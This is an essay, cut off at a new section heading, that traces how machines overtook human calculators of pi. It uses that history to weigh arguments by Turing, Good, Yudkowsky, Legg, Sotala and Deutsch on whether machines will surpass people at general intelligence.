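# Machines surpassed people at calculating pi: will the same happen with general intelligence?

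## How the calculation of pi passed from people to machines

Pi, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, begins 3.14159, and its digits go on forever without settling into a repeating pattern. People calculated them by hand for more than two thousand years. Machines took over in the middle of the twentieth century, and no person now competes with them. Many AI researchers expect the same to happen with general intelligence, the ability to do the whole range of cognitive tasks that people can do, including learning new ones. Others think arithmetic is the wrong precedent. Knowing how machines surpassed people at calculating pi, and which features of the task made that possible, helps in judging between these views.

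The word "computer" meant a person until around 1950, according to *The Life of Pi* (Borwein, 2012). Human computers did long calculations by hand, as a job or a pastime. They followed an algorithm, a finite set of exact instructions that gives the answer to anyone who follows it step by step. People had algorithms for pi centuries before they had electronic machines to run them. Today's general AI systems are language models, which developers train to predict text, and agents, which are language models that work through a task by themselves over many steps with tools such as a code interpreter. Nobody wrote out the rules by which a language model answers a question, as people did for calculating pi.

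### The recipe

Borwein credits Archimedes, around 250 BCE, with the first true algorithm for pi. Archimedes calculated the perimeters of one polygon inside a circle and another around it, since the circumference lies between the two. Starting with six sides and doubling up to 96, he showed that pi is between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7. Further doubling can give any number of digits, but each doubling shrinks the error only by a factor of four. Ludolph van Ceulen, the last of the great polygon calculators, used polygons with up to 2⁶² sides and got 35 correct digits.

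Calculus opened a quicker route, through the arctangent. The arctangent of a number is the angle whose tangent is that number. An angle of 45 degrees has a tangent of exactly 1, and in radians, the unit that mathematicians prefer for angles, 45 degrees is π/4. So arctan 1 = π/4, and anyone who can calculate an arctangent can calculate pi. An endless sum does it, for any x from −1 to 1:

arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 + …

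With x = 1 this becomes 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …, which looks simple but is useless in practice. The terms shrink so slowly that each further digit takes about ten times as many terms as the one before, so n digits take about 10ⁿ terms. Hayes (2014), a writer for *American Scientist* who retraced the most famous hand calculation of pi, estimates that 700 digits would take more than 10⁷⁰⁰ terms, which no person or machine will ever be able to add up.

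The English mathematician John Machin found the way round in 1706. The sum converges much faster when x is small, and Machin's formula replaces the one slow arctangent with two fast ones:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

At x = 1/5, each power of x in the sum is 25 times smaller than the last, so each term adds about 1.4 digits. At x = 1/239, each power is about 57,000 times smaller, so each term adds nearly five digits. The number of terms needed is now proportional to the number of digits, whereas before, each extra digit required ten times as many terms.

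Hayes works the first three terms of each sum to five decimal places:

- arctan(1/5) ≈ 0.20000 − 0.00267 + 0.00006 = 0.19739
- arctan(1/239) ≈ 0.00418 (the second and third terms are zero to five places)
- π ≈ 4 × (4 × 0.19739 − 0.00418) = 4 × 0.78538 = 3.14152

Pi is 3.14159 to five decimal places, so six terms and a few minutes of school arithmetic give an answer within 0.00007 of it. The same method gives more digits with more terms and longer numbers.

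### Shanks and the 707 digits

William Shanks (1812–1882) ran a boarding school in Houghton-le-Spring, a small town in the north-east of England, and calculated mathematical constants in his spare time. He began on pi late in 1850. According to *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026), he calculated in the mornings before work and checked the results in the afternoons. The first 607 digits took nearly two and a half years, or about two digits every three days.

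Shanks eventually worked out 506 terms for arctan(1/5) alone, each to 709 places. Hayes points out that the 253 positive terms, written as one addition sum, would come to almost 180,000 digits and cover a sheet of paper two metres wide and one metre high. Shanks could break the sum into pieces, but each break meant more copying, more digits to carry across, and more chances to misalign a column. Erwin Engert, an enthusiast who calculated 100 digits by hand and documented the process, estimated that the working for all 707 places would fill more than 5,000 pages.

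A good human computer also knew when to skip the arithmetic. Many terms in the arctan(1/5) sum are repeating decimals with a short period. The fifth, for example, is 0.000000056888…, and Shanks surely just wrote a row of 8s. Skipping the arithmetic in this way was sensible, but it probably ruined his calculation.

In January 1853 a paper under the name of Shanks's old teacher, William Rutherford, gave pi to 530 places. Rutherford had confirmed 440 of them, and the rest were correct apart from some misprints and the rounding at the end. That spring Shanks extended the calculation to 607 places for a privately printed book. The 248th term of the arctan(1/5) sum repeats every 210 digits, so extending it took no arithmetic. Shanks only had to copy digits he had already written, but he seems to have left out a zero, which shifted the term's later digits one place to the left. His sum for arctan(1/5)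 therefore first goes wrong at the 530th place, and because Machin's formula multiplies that sum by 16, his value of pi first goes wrong at the 528th.

Hayes and Engert each found this slip by working backwards from the wrong digits. Hayes then found what looks like a second error, five digits missing from the 72nd term. At least two more errors date from the same weeks, and Hayes cannot explain either. All four look clerical. After almost 530 correct digits, Shanks made four mistakes in the next 80. Hayes can only guess at the reason, suggesting that Shanks, then 41, may have been rushing to get the book to its subscribers or that his eyesight may have been failing.

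In 1873 Shanks extended his value of pi to 707 places, but he built on his earlier calculations, so the new digits were wrong from the start. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had noticed that the 607-digit value contained only 44 sevens, where an even spread would give about 61. But a shortage of that size can occur by chance, and it could not have shown where an error was. The wrong digits went undetected for over ninety years, during which Shanks's 527 correct digits remained the record, until D. F. Ferguson recalculated pi on a mechanical desk calculator in the mid-1940s and got different ones.

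### The machine records

In 1949 ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer belonging to the US Army, calculated 2,037 digits of pi in 70 hours. It could do 5,000 additions a second, about a thousand times as many as earlier machines, but it could store only 200 digits, so its operators had to keep feeding its output back in. Borwein notes that into the 1970s every computer calculation of pi still used classical formulas, usually of Machin's type.

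The milestones below come from tables Borwein compiled, a later table in Bailey and Borwein's *Pi Day Is Upon Us Again and We Still Do Not Know*, and the running list on the *y-cruncher* page. Alexander Yee keeps that list and wrote y-cruncher, the program behind the recent records.

| Year | Who | Correct digits | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1706 | Machin | 100 | by hand |
| 1853 | William Shanks | 527 | by hand |
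| 1947 | Ferguson | 808 | desk calculator |
| 1949 | Reitwiesner and colleagues | 2,037 | ENIAC |
| 1961 | Daniel Shanks and Wrench | 100,265 | electronic computer |
| 1973 | Guilloud and Bouyer | 1,001,250 | electronic computer |
| 1989 | Kanada and Tamura | 1.07 billion | supercomputer |
| 2002 | Kanada and colleagues | 1.24 trillion | supercomputer |
| 2011 | Kondo and Yee | 10 trillion | home-built PC |
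| 2022 | Iwao | 100 trillion | Google's cloud |
| 2025 | StorageReview | 314 trillion | one server |

The last entry belongs to StorageReview, a site that tests data-storage hardware. Its server had two 192-core processors and forty solid-state drives, and it ran without interruption for 110 days, from 31 July to 18 November 2025. The calculation is still the record. Guinness World Records recognised it in June in *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), and Yee's list, last updated on 25 October 2026, has no calculation of pi to more digits.

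### Faster machines and better methods

How much of this did the hardware do? The answer turns on how the work grows as the numbers get longer.

Multiplying two n-digit numbers the way children learn it takes n² small multiplications, because every digit of the first number is multiplied by every digit of the second. Zacharias Dase, a nineteenth-century calculating prodigy, once worked out 200 digits of pi in his head over two months. According to Borwein, Dase needed six minutes to multiply two 20-digit numbers and 8 hours 45 minutes to multiply two 100-digit numbers. Five times as many digits should mean 25 times the work, but Dase took almost 90 times as long, presumably because he also had much more to remember.

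Calculating n digits of pi from Machin's formula also takes about n² steps, for a slightly different reason. The number of terms is proportional to n, and each term requires dividing an n-digit number by a short one, which takes about n steps.

By Borwein's figures, a good processor in 2010 did 9.6 billion arithmetic operations a second, about two million times ENIAC's rate. If the work grows with the square of the number of digits, that speedup multiplies the digits computed in a given time by only its square root, about 1,400. With faster hardware alone, ENIAC's 70-hour calculation would have produced just under three million digits. The comparison is crude, because ENIAC lost much of its time to moving data in and out and an "operation" is not quite the same on the two machines, but the actual record in 2010 was five trillion digits. Kondo and Yee did use more than one processor and more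 than 70 hours. Under the same rule, though, a hundred times the work yields only ten times the digits, so most of the gap came from better mathematics.

Part of it was a better series. In the 1980s the brothers David and Gregory Chudnovsky found a variant of a formula by the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan:

1/π = 12 × Σ (−1)ᵏ (6k)! (13591409 + 545140134k) / ((3k)! (k!)³ 640320^(3k + 3/2)), summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …

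The first term alone gives 3.14159265358973, which is right to 13 decimal places, and each later term adds about 14 digits, ten times as many as a term of the arctan(1/5) sum. As with Machin's formula, though, doubling the number of digits still doubles the number of terms needed.

The larger gain came from a different way of multiplying. A long number can be treated as a polynomial whose coefficients are its digits. Schoolbook multiplication pairs every coefficient of one polynomial with every coefficient of the other. The faster method evaluates both polynomials at enough well-chosen points, multiplies the two values at each point, and finds the one polynomial that fits the products. The fast Fourier transform does the evaluation and the final reconstruction in about n log n steps for n-digit numbers. For two numbers of a million digits each, that means tens of millions of steps instead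 of a trillion. Borwein dates the transform's use in long multiplication to 1965.

To exploit this, a program adds the terms of the Chudnovsky series as exact fractions, combining neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, until most of the work is a few multiplications of very large whole numbers. The Chudnovsky method takes about n(log n)³ steps in total, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog.

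For a trillion digits, n = 10¹², and the two rules compare as follows if one ignores constant factors:

- Schoolbook methods: n² = 10²⁴ steps.
- Chudnovsky with fast multiplication: the logarithm of 10¹² to base 2 is about 40, and 40³ is 64,000, so n(log n)³ ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁶ steps.

The ratio is about 16 million, or 47 million with natural logarithms. The calculation also ignores constants that affect the result, so the ratio can only be given as "roughly ten million". That is larger than the two-million-fold gain in speed between ENIAC and a 2010 processor.

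The same calculation at a thousand digits gives a ratio of about one. Shanks would have gained almost nothing from fast multiplication, because it helps only with numbers far too long for a person to handle. The gains from hardware and algorithms therefore can't be neatly separated, because faster hardware made it possible to work with very long numbers, and on those numbers the better algorithm is millions of times faster.

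Software and hardware have both continued to improve. In *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, Yee and Kondo report that their 10-trillion-digit calculation took 371 days, while the next, to 12.1 trillion digits, took 94. They credit better software and two years of hardware improvements. More recently, the bottleneck has moved from arithmetic to storage. StorageReview's server read and wrote more than 200 million gigabytes during its record run, and the company attributes the record to the server's drives.

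Machines took over carrying out the calculations, but people invented almost all of the methods. Mathematicians found the series and the fast multiplication algorithms, and Yee wrote the program.

### Scale

On a recent laptop, y-cruncher calculates a billion digits of pi in about ten seconds. Shanks calculated 527 correct digits in two and a half years of spare time. The laptop produces more than ten trillion times as many digits per second, and even that understates the difference, because later digits take more work than early ones.

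The machine also used far less energy per digit than a person. The record run used 4,305 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a human brain, running on about 20 watts, uses in 25 years. It produced 314 trillion digits, at 13.7 kilowatt-hours per trillion. Shanks's brain used something like 440 kilowatt-hours in the years he spent on the first 607 digits, including the time he spent sleeping, eating and working at the boarding school. At the server's rate, that much energy would produce about 32 trillion digits.

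None of these digits has a use. Bailey and Borwein point out that 40 digits are more than enough to calculate the circumference of the Milky Way to within the size of a proton.

### Checking the answer

Machines also make mistakes in long calculations, because drives fail and programs have bugs. According to Yee, the 2025 run was StorageReview's third attempt at an uninterrupted calculation; hardware and software faults interrupted the first two, but both still produced correct digits and set a new record. This was possible because the program checks for errors as it runs and regularly saves its state, so it can return to the last good point after a fault.

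The rules in Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher* require anyone who claims a record for a constant to calculate it twice with different algorithms and get the same digits. This check works because a single error anywhere in a run almost certainly spoils the final digits, and two unrelated methods are very unlikely to go wrong in the same way. In 1986 a pair of pi programs exposed hardware faults in a Cray-2 supercomputer that the manufacturer's tests had missed.

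Pi also has a shortcut. In the mid-1990s a computer program searching for relations between numbers turned up a new formula for pi, whose terms contain powers of 16. With it one can calculate a few digits at some distant position, in base 16, without calculating the ones before. If those agree with the last digits of the long run, the long run is almost certainly right. For the 300-trillion-digit record of April 2025, the calculation took 225 days and the check took just over six hours. Ferguson had to redo the whole of Shanks's work to find the error in it. (Errors in AI systems' long reasoning are harder to catch in this way, because few questions come with a second, independent algorithm.)

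### A forecast about sevens

In his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose used the question of whether ten consecutive sevens occur in the digits of pi as an example of something people would probably never know. Yasumasa Kanada found them by computer eight years later, according to a Berkeley Lab release on a 2011 article by Bailey and Borwein.

The guess was reasonable at the time. If the digits of pi behave like random ones, a run of ten sevens should appear about once in every ten billion places, and at the start of 1989 the record was 201 million digits. A search of all the digits then known had perhaps a one-in-fifty chance of finding such a run. But by July 1997, Kanada and Daisuke Takahashi had calculated 51.5 billion digits, in which one would expect several.

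Penrose underestimated how much computing people would have. Everybody knew how to look for the sevens in pi, and the only doubt was whether anyone could ever search far enough. His mistake is good evidence against predicting that a task can never be completed when the procedure for it is known, but much weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody has a procedure.

### Why the task suited machines

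Machin's formula, an explicit rule for calculating pi, was 243 years old when ENIAC used it. The engineers who built electronic computers had to make machines that could add and divide quickly, but they did not have to discover anything about pi. Anyone who argues that machines will surpass people at general intelligence in the same way has to identify a counterpart to that formula.

The calculation also doesn't depend on any fact about the world. Shanks chose it partly because he wanted an original achievement that would not subject him "either to great tension of thought, or to consult books". A program for pi starts from a handful of fixed numbers and needs no further information. Running it doesn't require persuading anyone or waiting for an experiment, and the correct digits are the same in 2026 as they were in 1853, when Shanks was calculating them.

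Anyone with a second method can also check the result with a small fraction of the effort it took to produce. People could therefore measure progress objectively, and they soon discovered faulty machines and programs.

Calculating pi to many digits takes an enormous number of easy steps that must all be done exactly, and people are bad at this kind of work. Shanks understood the mathematics, but as far as anyone can tell, he got the last 180 of his 707 digits wrong because of a few copying errors, the first of which was a missing zero.

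## The argument that general intelligence will follow arithmetic

Many AI researchers believe that thinking, like calculating pi, consists of steps, though far more complicated ones that nobody has written down. They believe machines will surpass people at thinking too, once people know how to build machines that can do it. The extrapolation is this inference from machines' superiority at extended computation (a calculation of very many exact steps, each following a known rule) to their future superiority in general intelligence.

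Hardly anyone rests the whole case on arithmetic. People who make the argument tend to mention calculators alongside cranes and racing cars, and they add reasons of other kinds, from evolution and from the physics of computer hardware. Set out in full, though, the extrapolation needs four premises:

1. The process premise: general intelligence is a process that a machine can carry out.
2. The discovery premise: people can work out that process, or train a system that carries it out.
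3. The transfer premise: the machine's advantages in arithmetic (speed, memory, exactness and copying) carry over to that process.
4. The payoff premise: those advantages make a machine far better than people at most intellectual tasks.

The counterparts of all four are true for pi. An algorithm exists, people found it, electronic machines run it much faster than a person with a pencil, and the extra speed directly produces more digits.

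### If a premise fails

If the process premise is false, some part of human thought is not a procedure, and no amount of hardware will reproduce it. Machines could still surpass people at one task after another, as they did at arithmetic, but they would never match the whole range of human thought. If only the discovery premise is false, a thinking machine is possible but nobody ever builds one. People would be like someone who knows that pi has a millionth digit but has no formula for calculating it.

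Suppose instead that people do build such a machine and the transfer premise is false. The machine thinks, but not much faster or more reliably than a person. Perhaps the process needs so much computation that a whole data centre can barely run it at human speed. The machine would still transform the economy if it were cheap enough, but it wouldn't be superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

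The payoff premise is the easiest to overlook, because it seems obvious that more thinking gives better results. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a scenario in which more thinking hardly improves results, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the "intelligence fizzle". Most interesting problems in this scenario need exponentially more computing for each fixed gain in performance, so w units of mental work produce a result of only about log w. With natural logarithms, a million units give 13.8 and a billion give 20.7, so a thousand times the work improves the result by half. A machine that reinvested its 13.8 units of gain in improving itself would change the result only in the fifth decimal place.

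In the fizzle scenario, engineers can build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann. But millions of copies achieve only slightly more than a single copy, and human experts are cheaper, so life changes little. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this, and defends a view at the opposite extreme. The scenario is useful because the argument's first two premises are true in it but the conclusion is false.

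### Turing, Good and Legg

The expectation that machines will outthink people is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Two years after ENIAC's calculation of pi, Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, proposed machines that would store memories, index their experiences, learn from a kind of education and include a random element. He expected that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He added that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

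Turing's reasons have little to do with fast arithmetic. He expected the machine to learn, rather than follow rules of thought that someone had first written out, as Machin had written out a formula for pi. The 1951 version of the argument is therefore closer to how developers build AI systems now than to how people programmed ENIAC.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, added a further step in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought this was certain to follow, but many people have since questioned it, as Yudkowsky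 observes.

This didn't happen with pi. Calculating digits doesn't make a program better at writing such programs, so people had to supply nearly all the improvements. Good's argument therefore gives machines an advantage they never had in arithmetic. It also needs its own assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields a proportional increase in the intelligence of what it designs. If each round of improvement yields much less than the one before, the explosion slows to a stop. The extrapolation could still succeed in that case, because people could keep making the improvements themselves, as they did with pi.

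Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist at the AI company Google DeepMind, made this case in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a company podcast interview by Hannah Fry. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term Legg helped to popularise.) Fry asked whether AI could produce new science, as Einstein did with general relativity, and Legg thought it could. He argued that a data centre can exceed a brain in power supply, size, signal frequency and signal speed, each by a factor of roughly a million to a hundred million. He therefore thought that human intelligence was "absolutely not" the upper limit.

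People can't outrun a dragster over 100 metres, lift more than a crane or see further than the Hubble telescope, and Legg expects machines to surpass people in cognition too. He said that they already do so in storing information, since nobody holds more of it than Google, and that reasoning will follow.

However, Legg said machines will go far beyond human intelligence "as our understanding of how to build intelligent systems develops", so his prediction depends on the discovery premise. Without that premise the hardware ratios are irrelevant, because a data centre with no suitable program doesn't think. Legg also distinguished matching typical people from matching exceptional ones. A machine that can do what most people can do would not show that its developers know everything needed to invent a new theory in physics. He left open whether computational complexity might keep machines from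 getting much better than people at some things, so he did not assert the payoff premise for every task.

The comparison with cranes refutes the idea that human abilities mark some natural limit. But engineers knew before they built cranes that lifting depends on force and that a bigger engine supplies more of it. The transfer and payoff premises assert that general intelligence resembles force in this respect, so the crane can't be evidence for them.

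### A world that cannot add

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) is a parable about trying to build a machine without understanding the task. It describes a world where people evolved the ability to count and add sheep but don't know how they do it. Philosophers there write "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen", as though number words were labels with no inner structure.

Engineers in this world build calculators out of stored facts. Experts type in the sums of numbers between zero and one hundred, and the calculator looks up the answer. It returns an error for two hundred plus two hundred, although any person can see the answer is four hundred. Many philosophers conclude that calculators only simulate addition. Other machines work on a narrower range, such as numbers between twenty and thirty. The best experts think it will be at least a hundred years before a calculator can add as well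 as a twelve-year-old.

Some people propose storing more facts, or having the machine learn them by observing apples or reading the Web. Others want to copy evolution, wait for arithmetic to emerge from a complex system, or scan a whole brain. One commentator blames a lack of computing power and calculates from Moore's law that the problem will be solved between 4:00 and 4:30 a.m. on 27 April 2031. Others think machine addition is impossible, and appeal to Gödel's theorem or to a version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a system follows rules for symbols without understanding them.

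They all lack a general method, like carrying in addition. A table of the sums of any two numbers from 0 to 100 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. A table for numbers of up to three digits has a million, and one for numbers of up to six digits has a trillion. But somebody who knows how to carry needs only the hundred sums of one-digit numbers to add numbers of any length.

Nobody in the parable looks for that rule. According to Yudkowsky, people who call arithmetic "emergent" and people who call it "unknowable" make the same mistake of treating their own ignorance as a property of arithmetic. Each clever scheme seems as if it might work because its inventor doesn't know enough to see the obstacle.

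Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that this is evidence from fiction, so he gives an example from the history of AI. If a burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if there was also a small earthquake nearby, there probably wasn't. Researchers once devised dozens of special logics to capture this sort of reasoning and kept having to patch them. Judea Pearl then explained exactly why ordinary logic was the wrong tool and offered a compact replacement, graphical models, which represent how probabilities depend on one another.

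The parable shows how someone who extrapolates from arithmetic to general intelligence can stay confident after decades of disappointing machines. In it, calculators are worse than children until someone discovers carrying, and then even a cheap one beats everyone. The parable also gives some support to the process premise, since a skill can seem mysterious to the people who have it and still turn out to be a short procedure. But Yudkowsky picked a skill that he already knew could be reduced to a short procedure. General intelligence may have no equivalent of carrying, or may need thousands of such insights.

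The parable has also aged badly in one respect. One of the proposals it ridicules is to use neural networks, because "you can train them to do things without knowing how they do them". Developers now make language models and other learned systems (programs whose behaviour comes from training) in much this way. Yudkowsky's lesson was that clever strategies for getting round one's ignorance end badly. Yet Legg said in 2025 that such systems already spoke far more languages than any person and had phenomenal general knowledge, though they were still weak at some things that most people find easy. So people can get a long way without the missing insight, and the discovery premise has to allow for progress through training as well as through understanding.

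### The argument from mental arithmetic

AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, argues that the ceiling on intelligence is probably far above people. Evolution cannot plan ahead, and humans are merely the first generally intelligent design that worked, so they are unlikely to be close to the best possible one.

The favourite illustration of this argument is people's weakness at arithmetic. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that a person needs full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. The schoolbook method takes only nine one-digit multiplications and a few additions. He argues that evolution shaped people to hunt and cook deer and to argue for a larger share of the meat, and that the arguing probably required most of the brainpower. On this view, doing physics with such a brain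 is a remarkable improvisation, and we can learn little from Einstein about what a mind designed for physics could do.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander writes that a brain solves complicated differential equations in milliseconds whenever its owner catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. The brain can in principle store 2.5 petabytes, or 2.5 million gigabytes, but Alexander can't always remember a sixteen-digit credit card number. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator does only a couple of operations a second, no matter how fast the computer is.

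If people do abstract thinking the way the girl does her homework, a machine could beat them with no more raw power than a brain, as long as it used that power directly. In one way, this argument is stronger than Legg's hardware ratios, because it would still work if data centres were no more powerful than brains.

A fielder may not solve any equations to catch a ball, since running so that the ball stays at a steady angle in view is enough to reach it. But recognising the ball and controlling the run take a great deal of computation, so the contrast with multiplication still holds.

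The larger problem is that arithmetic is close to the worst case for people. The argument shows that people perform far below what is possible at tasks evolution never prepared them for. It doesn't show this for tasks evolution did prepare them for, such as seeing, moving and, if Yudkowsky is right, persuading each other. People may be much closer to the limit at those tasks, so how far machines outperform people at multiplication is a poor guide to how far they would at negotiation. Science probably lies somewhere in between, since it uses abilities that evolved for other purposes.

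Evolution also bears on how quickly machines would pass through the human range. Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end. He puts the last two almost together because their brains have nearly the same design. If he is right, a machine that reaches the level of an average person could pass Einstein almost at once. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw a version of this diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

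Alexander found that argument convincing until he saw evidence collected by the researcher Katja Grace. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs also improved gradually for most of their history. Alexander suggests, without much confidence, that people might be so far beyond other animals that the range among people is huge too. Machines would then take a long time to cross that range. It would also mean that evolution had increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. None of this implies that intelligence has a low upper limit, so Grace's evidence counts against machines overtaking people suddenly but not against them doing so eventually.

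### The advantages claimed for machines

AISafety.info lists six advantages that machines could have over brains. Legg and others also claim an advantage in memory, which isn't on that list. The last column of the table compares each claim with the history of pi.

| Advantage | The claim | Did it help with pi? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A computer can fill a warehouse, while a baby's head must fit through the birth canal | Yes: the record server used forty drives |
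| Serial speed | Signals can travel millions of times faster than in a brain | Yes |
| Memory | Computers store far more information than anyone can remember | Yes: ENIAC's 200-digit store held it back |
| Copying | Developers can run many copies of one trained system, and the copies can share skills | A little: anyone can copy a pi program, but one calculation gains little from copies |
| Self-modification | A system can edit its own code | No: people rewrote the programs |
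| Choice of algorithms | Machines can use methods that brains cannot | Yes: fast multiplication helps only with numbers too long for people |
| Tirelessness | A machine works day and night without losing motivation | Yes: the record run lasted 110 days |

AISafety.info notes that faster signals let a computer finish the same computation in a millionth of the time only if it also does a million times as much computing per second. Self-modification is hard for today's systems because neither people nor the systems themselves understand well how they work, although some kinds of self-modification don't require such understanding, according to AISafety.info. The site also argues that whatever process improves a machine's intelligence could improve its courage or determination, which some people think matter more to success than intelligence.

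AISafety.info combines these advantages by comparing an advanced AI system to a hive of thousands or millions of geniuses who share information instantly. It argues that such a system could not solve every problem but would greatly outperform people in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. This claim goes well beyond what the table supports, because the hive depends mostly on copying, which did very little to advance the calculation of pi.

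Exactness is missing from the list, although it mattered as much as speed when machines took over from Shanks. A pi program is exact because each step follows a rule that a person can check. A learned system has no such rules for most of what it does, so running on exact hardware does not make it exact. It can use a calculator for arithmetic, but most questions can't be answered that way.

### How much room there is above human experts

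Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, examines the payoff premise more cautiously in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), using research on how people become experts. Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from small amounts of data, which actions will best further one's goals, an idea adapted from a formal definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter. The question is then how much better than people a machine could become at this kind of prediction.

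Sotala takes the limits on prediction seriously, but their existence doesn't mean that people are close to them. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors in next week's forecast, and for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. Societies are probably no easier to predict than weather. Sotala also accepts that no intelligence could draw up one plan that covers every contingency.

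Experts themselves get by without such plans. They build up what psychologists call mental representations, which let them recognise a situation and know what to do. Sotala retells the story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter than it should have been, and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and at first he put the decision down to extrasensory perception. The floor collapsed a moment after his order because the main fire was in a basement that nobody knew about.

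People acquire this sort of skill only in fields that are regular enough and give quick feedback. Sotala cites a survey of professions in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts perform badly. A machine would face the same obstacle in fields with no usable feedback. But better tools can change which fields those are. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

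Sotala cites a forecasting contest about world events as evidence that there is room to improve even in a difficult field. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 after a year and the rest scored 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. They had no special expertise in most of the questions, and at least some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably didn't weigh vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala infers that modest increases in the number of factors a mind can handle might bring large gains. People can typically hold about three causes and six steps in a mental simulation, whereas computer models already use thousands of variables.

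Sotala warns against assuming that a machine with more memory would automatically be able to think about more. Working memory is the small store of things that a person can keep in mind at once, and someone who simulated a brain on a computer could not enlarge it by adding memory chips. People's working memories may differ because some people are better at separating relevant information from irrelevant, which is more a matter of software. So the extra memory that helped machines calculate pi may not help them think unless they also have new algorithms.

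Sotala's main argument for a high ceiling is that it would be an odd coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out just where human biology stops us. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, and none of them has anything to do with how useful more intelligence would be. Within the human range, the benefits don't seem to run out. In a long-running American study of gifted young people, all from the most able 1% of the population, 3% of the top quarter of the group later got tenure at a leading US university, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter. Among people selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level, 19% earned patents, compared with 7.5% of that top quarter.

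These figures fit the payoff premise but can't prove it. They compare people only with other people, so they aren't direct evidence about minds outside the human range. Tenure is also a competition for scarce posts, where a small lead can decide who gets one. The forecasting contest, too, compares people only with each other, so it shows that most people are well below the best but not how far the best are below the highest possible performance.

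Sotala also considers whether a machine would have to learn at the slow pace of real-world events. Chess and Go programs can practise against themselves because the rules are fully known. A program can't do that with human behaviour, but it can test its predictions against the enormous record of behaviour online. Physics would probably still need new experiments. Sotala concludes that there is "a reasonable chance" that AI could substantially outperform people in many domains, a much weaker claim than Legg's "absolutely not".

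### Which premises depend on arithmetic

Much of the case would survive even if electronic computers had turned out to be no better than people at long division. The process premise would be almost unaffected, because its usual support is that brains are physical objects that already carry out general intelligence. Even in the fizzle scenario, Yudkowsky grants that engineers could build a von Neumann, since von Neumann was physically realizable. Turing's learning machines and Good's self-improving ones would also be just as plausible, provided that computers were still good for something else.

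The example of pi doesn't support the discovery premise, because people had the formula long before they had the machines. Evidence for the premise has to come from the performance of learned systems and the judgement of people who build them. In December 2025 Legg saw no "fundamental blockers" to fixing the weaknesses AI systems had at the time, including in visual reasoning and in learning new skills over a long period. Legg is well placed to know, but he also works for a company whose business depends on his being right.

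Only the premise that machines' advantage in arithmetic will transfer to general intelligence would be open to serious doubt. Calculating pi is direct evidence that electronic hardware can carry out long chains of steps far faster than any brain, and can keep going for months. Any other process that runs on the same hardware will gain some of that speed. How much depends on the process, and nobody knows how much general intelligence would gain.

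Arithmetic gives the payoff premise the least support. Calculating pi faster produces more digits, which is the only goal of the task. Success in running a company or finding a cure for a disease has no such fixed relationship to the amount of calculation. The premise has to rest on the arguments from evolution and expertise, and on the list of cranes, dragsters and telescopes. That list would be better evidence if someone had compiled it without knowing the results, because people naturally choose examples in which machines won and leave out tasks on which engineers have worked for decades with little success.

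Yudkowsky, who has probably done more than anyone to spread the argument from mental arithmetic, does not want to rely on historical parallels either. In 2013 he proposed studying how much improvement each further gain in brain size, speed or algorithms produces, rather than collecting analogies with supposedly similar events.

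## The view that machines will gain only speed and memory

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks machines will never have any advantage over people except speed and memory. He could therefore accept all of Legg's comparisons between data centres and brains, which show how fast a machine can work and how much it can hold. He wrote in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can, within limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. On this view, machines will surpass people at general intelligence as they did at calculating pi, by doing far more of something that people can already do.

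Deutsch made the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in the essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. The part about what computers can compute is much stronger than the part about what minds can understand.

### Any computer can run any program

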